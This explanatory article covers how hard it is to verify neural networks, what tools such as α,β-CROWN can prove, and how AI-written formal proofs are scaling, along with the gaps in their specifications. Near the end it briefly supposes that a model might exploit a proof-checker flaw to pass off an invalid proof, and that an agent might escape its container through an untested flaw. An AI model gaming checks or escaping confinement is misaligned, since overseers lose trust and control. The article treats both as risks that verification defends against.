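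Deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-hard. It is also in NP, because once we fix which neurons are on (positive) and which are off, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming can find a bad input if one exists for that pattern. The opposite question, whether every input is safe, is coNP-complete. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange proved in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that the problem remains hard with one layer and simple requirements. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies a polynomial bound that an earlier proof of membership in NP had left out.

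Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem is still NP-complete even if no layer has more than four neurons. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that computing the exact share of bad inputs is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula.

### Repeated passes, long texts and precision

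A recurrent network feeds its output back in as its next input. Bournez and colleagues show that a recurrent network with layers of four neurons can simulate any Turing machine. The network stores the two halves of the tape in the digits of two numbers and uses a third number as working space. A fourth records whether the network has read a digit that doesn't represent a tape symbol, which prevents meaningless starting points from producing false results. If the run has no time limit, it is undecidable whether such a network ever reaches a forbidden region.

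That proof needs numbers with unlimited digits. On a real computer, four 64-bit numbers have only 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of values, so the question becomes ordinary reachability in a succinct world, which is in PSPACE.

Precision also matters for transformers, the networks behind most language models. In a transformer, each position in a text draws information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which read a text and accept or reject it, and asks whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. This is a safety question if "accept" means that the text triggers a forbidden response.

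In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) obtained a higher complexity for transformers whose attention always selects exactly one position. The shortest text these transformers accept can be doubly exponentially long in the size of the network, because they can count that high. In the fixed-precision encoders that Sälzer and colleagues studied, rounding limits what attention can pick out of a long text.

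In the table, "short" means the limit is polynomial in the size of the input, and "long" means the limit is a number written in binary, which can be exponential in the size of the input.

| Network | Steps or text length | Precision | Can it produce the forbidden output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, single pass | One step | Exact | NP-complete |
| ReLU, repeated | Short | Exact | NP-complete |
| ReLU, repeated | Long | Exact | NEXP-complete |
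| ReLU, repeated | Unlimited | Exact | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | Short | Exact | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder | Long | Exact | NEXP-complete |
| Transformer encoder | Unlimited | Exact, or growing with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | Unlimited | Fixed | Decidable but NEXP-hard |
| Transformer that attends to one position | Unlimited | Fixed | EXPSPACE-complete |

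Real language models limit the length of their input, which rules out texts of doubly exponential length. If the limit is 1,000 tokens and there are 100,000 possible tokens, a verifier has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts to consider. The problem is then in NP, because anyone given a harmful text can check it by running the model. However, an agent that writes a long answer and rereads it as it goes is closer to the repeated network. Sälzer and colleagues left out transformers that also generate text, because these models are so expressive that almost every such question about them is undecidable.

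### Bound propagation and branching

The best current tools calculate limits on each neuron's value and divide the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. Suppose a small network reads a number x between −1 and 1 from a sensor and sets the warehouse robot's speed to

y = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

The speed must never exceed 1.2 metres per second. The simplest check computes a range for each neuron's value and uses those ranges to bound the output. The first neuron's value lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is too loose because it combines the first neuron's highest value with the second's lowest, although no single x produces both.

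Linear bound propagation keeps track of how the neurons depend on x. The first neuron never exceeds the straight line x + 1, which joins its values at the two ends of the range. The second is never below α(2x − 1) for any α between 0 and 1. Therefore

y ≤ x + 1 − α(2x − 1).

With α = 0, this allows speeds of up to 2. With α = 1/2, the terms in x cancel and the bound drops to 1.5, the best this method can give here.

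The verifier then branches on whether the first neuron is on. If it is off, y can't be above 0. If it is on, its value is exactly 2x, and choosing α = 1 for the second neuron gives y ≤ 2x − (2x − 1) = 1. The speed is at most 1 in both cases, so the network is safe.

A neuron needs branching only if its input can be either positive or negative. With 300 such neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but good bounds usually settle many cases at once. A verifier can also skip branching and rely on the bounds alone, which takes only polynomial time but gives up completeness, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes.

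The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, works this way and runs on graphics processors. It automatically adjusts the slopes (the α in its name) to tighten the bounds, and uses a second set of adjustable numbers, β, to account for the branches already chosen.

### What the tools can prove

An annual competition tests these tools on networks and requirements that researchers submit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a main track with 3,373 problems, on networks with between 100 and 138 million parameters (the learned weights and constants). The problems in a benchmark generally share a time limit of six hours. α,β-CROWN won again. Two Stony Brook researchers took second place with a tool they created in two months using the AI agent Claude Code.

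*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95%. It proved 1,493 requirements and found counterexamples to the other 1,082. The table, taken from the same paper, gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks, including two from a second track.

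| Network | Parameters | Time per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Image classifier, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 137 | 38 | 25 |
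| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | At most 20 minutes on average | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 125 | 0 | 75 |

The tools have improved greatly on the aircraft networks. When Katz and colleagues first studied these networks, some problems took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within the time limit. Not every benchmark has three tools that solve all its problems, but α,β-CROWN and two other tools also solved all 100 problems that came from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, so NP-hardness was no obstacle at that size.

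The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet the tool solved every problem about it. The transformer benchmark excludes easy problems, which accounts for some of the difference. Each VGG-16 problem also covers only small changes to the pixels of one image, so most neurons are likely to stay on or stay off, and few need branching. Tools also solved every problem about image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, which is few enough to divide the input region itself into pieces.

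Most of the requirements are correspondingly narrow. A typical one is that the network must give the same answer when every pixel of a given photograph changes by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. A proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look like the same photograph. The aircraft requirements are broader and closer to what a safety engineer would want, since they restrict the network's advice over ranges of distances, angles and speeds.

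Language models are much larger than any of these networks. Many developers don't publish the sizes of their best models, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, which entered the competition in 2022 and was still its largest network in 2026. Kimi K2 is a transformer, and it has about 13 million times as many parameters as the largest vision transformer in the table.

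Other work has gone somewhat further with transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed bounds for models with up to 265,000 parameters, taking about 54 seconds per input for the largest. It also certifies the output of BERT-tiny, a small language model that judges whether film reviews are positive, on at least 27 of 30 test sentences under very small perturbations. Some of its experiments extend to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters.

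The tools also make mistakes. A 2025 benchmark contained 50 false requirements with well-hidden counterexamples. One tool reported proofs of 12 of these requirements, and another reported proofs of 18. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs on hardware that rounds. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a requirement on one machine and satisfied it on another. They hope to eventually require the tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

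### Networks that act repeatedly

An agent runs its network many times, and each action affects what the agent observes next. A verifier can join several copies of the network to a model of the environment and compute bounds through the whole chain, but errors in the bounds compound. If the error at each step widens the range of possible positions by 5%, the range is about 130 times too wide after 100 steps.

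Like an inductive invariant, a certificate function avoids this because the verifier has to check only single steps. Suppose a robot is d metres from a wall, approaches it at v metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs v²/2 metres to stop. Let

B = v²/2 − d.

Suppose a neural network controls a robot that must stop before it reaches a wall. The verifier can use a certificate function called a barrier function, B, which is zero or less as long as the robot can still stop in time, and positive if it has gone through the wall. Full braking keeps B constant, so B can't rise above zero if the robot brakes fully whenever B reaches zero. The verifier therefore only has to prove that the network commands full braking when B is zero.

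For most systems nobody knows a suitable formula, so researchers train a second network to act as the barrier function. They combine the agent's network, the model of the environment and the barrier into one network, and the tools described above can check the condition in a single pass. This replaces a question about unlimited runs, which may be undecidable, with a coNP question. If the check fails, the agent may still be safe, so the researchers can train another barrier.

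Researchers have verified only small systems this way. The 2025 competition included 12 barrier-type certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, such as positions and speeds. α,β-CROWN proved six correct and found faults in the other six. In another benchmark, it used a Lyapunov function, which must decrease as the system approaches its target, to check whether a network would keep a simulated drone stable. The drone moved in a vertical plane, so six variables described its state. The tool proved 68 of the 80 requirements and refuted the rest. A small network approximated the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that network is accurate.

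A certificate, unlike a requirement about one photograph, has to hold throughout the state space, so the number of variables matters a great deal. Dividing each of six variables into 20 ranges gives 64 million boxes, and doing the same with twelve variables gives about 4 × 10¹⁵. Better bounds let a tool use larger boxes, but verifying an agent whose surroundings have thousands of variables requires some other source of structure.

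If the environment is random, the certificate can be a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never increases. Suppose a robot starts ten metres from a ledge and at each step moves one metre away with probability 2/3 or one metre closer with probability 1/3. Let V = (1/2)ᵈ, where d is its distance from the ledge. The expected value of V after a step is

2/3 × (1/2)ᵈ⁺¹ + 1/3 × (1/2)ᵈ⁻¹ = (1/2)ᵈ,

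so V doesn't increase on average. It starts at 1/1,024 and equals 1 at the ledge. A non-negative quantity of this kind reaches 1,024 times its starting value with probability at most 1/1,024, so the robot has less than a 0.1% chance of ever falling, however long it runs. Mathias Lechner, Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues trained networks to find such functions in 2022, for systems with two state variables.

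### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can reply that these results concern networks that nobody designed for verification. They can make a network easier to verify by calculating bounds on its output during training and penalising it when the worst value within the bounds would be a mistake. The network then tends to learn weights that keep the bounds tight. Developers can also restrict the network's architecture.

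The vision transformers in the competition show how making networks easier to verify can reduce their accuracy. Their designers limited them to two or three layers and trained them to resist small changes to images, in one case also using a penalty of this kind. The networks correctly classified 59.8% and 62.2% of unaltered images from a standard test with ten categories, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. Some of this gap comes from the networks' tiny size, so it overstates how much the training reduced accuracy. Even with the small size and special training, the best tool could not settle 75 of the 200 problems.

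Special training does not ensure that the requirement is true, either. In a benchmark with nine image classifiers, six of which had such training, α,β-CROWN proved only 22 of 180 requirements and refuted 131. The results were similar for networks that recognise road signs and in which most or all of the parameters could only be 1 or −1. The tool found failures in 43 of the 45 problems and proved none. The network whose parameters were all 1 or −1 was also less accurate. It classified 81.5% of German signs correctly, compared with 96.5% for the best version, although it also worked from smaller images.

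The architecture of two-level lattice networks allows fast specialised checks, and five general-purpose tools solved all 32 problems about them. But these networks were randomly generated and had only two inputs, so the results provide little evidence about how well a useful agent could perform if restricted to this architecture.

Small controllers, by contrast, may be easy to verify, because a network that steers a drone or advises a pilot has few inputs and engineers can state what it must do. A general agent that works with language is harder to verify, but developers could leave the main model unverified and verify a small network that acts as a gate. The sentence classifiers in the competition are a step in this direction. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. A language model converts each sentence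 into 30 numbers, which a classifier with 4,000 parameters uses to sort the sentence. The tool settled all 1,080 problems, but each proof covers only a box of numbers around known rewordings of one sentence. The language model that produces the numbers is unverified, and it may place a new rewording outside the box.

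## Does the ability to write proofs grow with capability?

The claim that verification must fall behind capability rests on the assumption that models don't get better at writing proofs as they become more capable. Better models can't overturn the hardness theorems, but engineers need proofs only about the systems they build, and a better prover might be able to write those proofs even as the systems grow. Ordinary software is the best place to test this, because people have spent decades proving programs correct by hand and have recorded how much work it took.

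### The cost of proofs written by hand

The usual benchmark is seL4, the central part of an operating system, which researchers proved correct in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about 435 lines of verified code per person-year. At that rate, a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years. The proofs for CompCert, a verified program that translates C into machine code, are about eight times as long as the program itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

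Much of the work of writing proofs is tedious, such as showing repeatedly that a program never reads past the end of a list. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argued that language models suit this work because their mistakes do little harm. If a model invents a step that doesn't follow, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. It predicted that verification would become far cheaper and go mainstream.

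### Turning tests into theorems

A large test of that prediction came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a company that builds AI for verifying programs. Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The researchers started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. A program converted the existing tests into formal specifications, which Claude had to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.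 The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them.

Attempting a proof can also reveal bugs that testing misses. Suppose a library copies a name from a file into a 16-byte space in memory, but skips the check that the name fits when the file begins with one particular eight-byte code. A fuzzer that picked those bytes at random would find the code about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tries. Real fuzzers choose inputs more cleverly, but they still miss some bugs. A prover has to show that the name fits on every path, so it can't complete the proof while this path exists, however rarely the program takes it.

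Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the study, according to OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

OpenNET reports that Claude's proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, people would have needed 18,000 person-years to write them, though this overstates the labor saved because an expert would have looked for a shorter argument. A line of C usually becomes several machine instructions, so Claude's proofs are probably much longer than seL4's for the same amount of source code. AI has made proofs easier to produce but not shorter, and the extra length is a small burden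 because a computer checks them.

Claude also proved much less about most of these libraries than the seL4 team proved about its kernel. An image library that turned every photograph black would satisfy the no-crash property, but the seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. In at least one case Claude did prove a result of this kind, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the public standard for its file format.

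### The same work on more realistic machines

The proofs about the 123 libraries apply to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor with musl, a simple version of the standard C library. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different version, glibc.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder the common case is. Even a simple glibc program executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before its main part begins. The routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions on RISC-V with musl, but the highly optimised version that glibc uses on the x86 processor Zellic and V12 studied has 316, including 45 jumps.

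Their project, which combined frontier models with expert guidance, began in mid-September 2026. By the end of October it had a proof about one complete program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Leip believes this is the first published proof of its kind for an x86 program that uses glibc. The theorem states that every run that reaches the program's main part ends in a specified way. The program may still crash while starting up, and the proof assumes a particular processor model, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference.

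Google DeepMind chose a more important target, the code that encrypts messages in the app Signal. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the compiled code as it runs on ARM processors. They proved, among other properties, that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after a theft. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents searched for the proofs on their own. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists what the proofs leave out, including group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and attacks that exploit side effects of computation, such as timing.

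### How quickly proof-writing has improved

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, when it was new, could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to act as its "project manager". In February 2026, Theorem announced that AI had translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook on program verification from the proof language Rocq to Lean. This took about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

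By September 2026, Claude had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task mathematicians had expected to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents, working largely on their own, wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. They produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 460 for each line of the final proof. Humans gave mathematical guidance only through occasional instructions about which part to do next.

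The model was general-purpose, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and was not built for proving theorems. This is good evidence that proof-writing improves with general capability, as Dalrymple expected when ARIA changed its plans.

Some of the progress came from better organisation. In the first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that mapped all the theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent could then prove one statement without following the rest of the project, much as compositional reasoning lets a verifier check one component at a time.

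Benchmarks of verified code generation test the whole task, from an English description to a program with a proof. One of them, CLEVER, requires a system to write a formal specification in Lean, then a program, and then a proof that the program meets the specification. The methods its creators tried in 2025 completed almost none of the problems. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, May 2026) reported that Claude Code wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of them. The two results aren't directly comparable, because writing a specification is only part of the task. The problems are also small compared with a real library.

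AI also writes more software that needs verifying, so none of this shows that verification is keeping up. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, guesses that if AI has multiplied the world's software by ten, it has multiplied the amount described as formally verified by perhaps a thousand. That growth starts from a very small base, but if the guess is even roughly right, the share of software described as formally verified is growing.

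### What people still have to check

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted or that the model of the machine is accurate. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions.

The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves, all of which people have to trust. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is about three times the length of the seL4 kernel. Reviewing it carefully at 100 lines an hour would take more than six weeks of full-time work. Many other proofs can reuse the processor rules without another review, but each new program needs its own specification.

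Formal statements can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose a robot is d metres from a wall and needs b metres to stop, and an engineer wants to prove that it can always stop in time. The obvious formal requirement is d − b ≥ 0. But if d and b are natural numbers in Lean, subtraction never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Every robot then meets the requirement, including one that is about to hit the wall. A model could prove the requirement in one line, and the checker would correctly accept the proof.

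The engineer can catch such mistakes by planting a bug, such as changing the robot's program so that it brakes too late, and asking for the proof again. If the prover still succeeds, the specification is too weak. This test can't show that a specification is complete, because it covers only the kinds of bug that someone thought to plant.

Mathematicians argued about this problem after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers in October 2026, many with Lean proofs. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, explains that the main worry is that Lean may have verified a different theorem from the one intended, rather than that Lean has bugs. Gasarch cites an argument by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen that the Lean versions do not correspond to the ordinary-language proofs. Gasarch thinks Lean has a good track record but is now in "uncharted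 territory".

Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of the 290 Lean files in the release, or 13%, did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. The proofs in those files can still be valid, but they prove something other than the claimed theorem. A similar rate would be alarming in safety work, where people might deploy a system because its proof passed.

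Mathematics is one of the easier cases because important theorems usually have short statements that many people have studied. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program called a comparator confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement as the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Most software has no agreed statement of what it should do, so there is nothing to compare a new specification with.

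People can also overestimate what a proof covers. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a joint effort to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, its system for producing evidence that a computation ran correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, May 2026) discusses a bug in that system and explains that the proofs had established strong properties for only certain parts of it. Keles recommends that people name the verified properties instead of talking about "formally verified software".

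Even a proof of the right statement depends on other software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib. According to jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find one in the unverified software that runs Lean programs. They also found a way to make the program stop responding, which the specification had not ruled out.

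The checker can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in Lean, since fixed, that allowed a few lines of nonsense to pass as a proof of the theorem. A model under pressure to produce a proof might exploit such a flaw. But a checker is much smaller than the proofs it checks, and people can write several independently. Novaknown reports that six checkers accepted Claude's 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so an invalid proof would have had to get past all six.

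### From programs to agents

Much of what surrounds an AI agent is ordinary software, so better proof-writing applies to it directly. This software includes the gate that blocks forbidden actions, the tools that the agent calls, the operating system that confines it and the network code that connects it to other computers. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes in code that real agents run on, though Tolmach and Klaus point out that this does not prove the toolkit correct.

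Others are working on lower levels of the same infrastructure. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes projects to verify computer hardware and the programs that run on graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic in neural networks.

Proofs about this software become more useful as agents improve, because an agent that is good at finding bugs could escape through a flaw in its container that testers missed. If a proof has ruled out such flaws, the agent would have to exploit something the proof doesn't model, such as the timing effects that the Signal proofs leave out.

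Engineers could prove that the program that runs a neural network does its arithmetic correctly, which would rule out some real faults. But the proof would not show that the network's actions are safe, because they depend on up to a trillion learned numbers that the proof treats as data.

A more capable prover might find arguments about a network that people would miss, such as a certificate function for a system with more than a few variables. But Claude's successes involved code that people had designed to work, and a prover can often reconstruct the designers' reasoning. A trained network has no such reasoning behind it to reconstruct, and it may have no short proof of safety, however good the prover is. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that other ways of inspecting models are getting less reliable.

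Requirements are also harder to state for an agent than for a library. Keles observes that correctness is easiest to define for software close to the machine, such as a database, and hardest for software close to the user, where it depends on taste and judgement. An assistant that writes letters and negotiates with suppliers is among the hardest cases. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds accepts that verification should be one of several safety methods, but expects that there will be some risks it can't address. He also doubts that developers can avoid those risks by building only tools, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next action and carrying out the answer.

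Agents can, however, move some of their decisions out of the network and into code, as they do with Soteria's verified plans. A model that is better at writing proofs could do this for longer plans and stricter rules. If it supplied a controller for the warehouse robot along with a proof of safety, nobody would need to understand the network that wrote them. This works for tasks whose decisions can be programmed in advance. If the agent has to judge each situation as it arises, the network still makes the choices, and the proof can cover only the limits that the surrounding code places on them.
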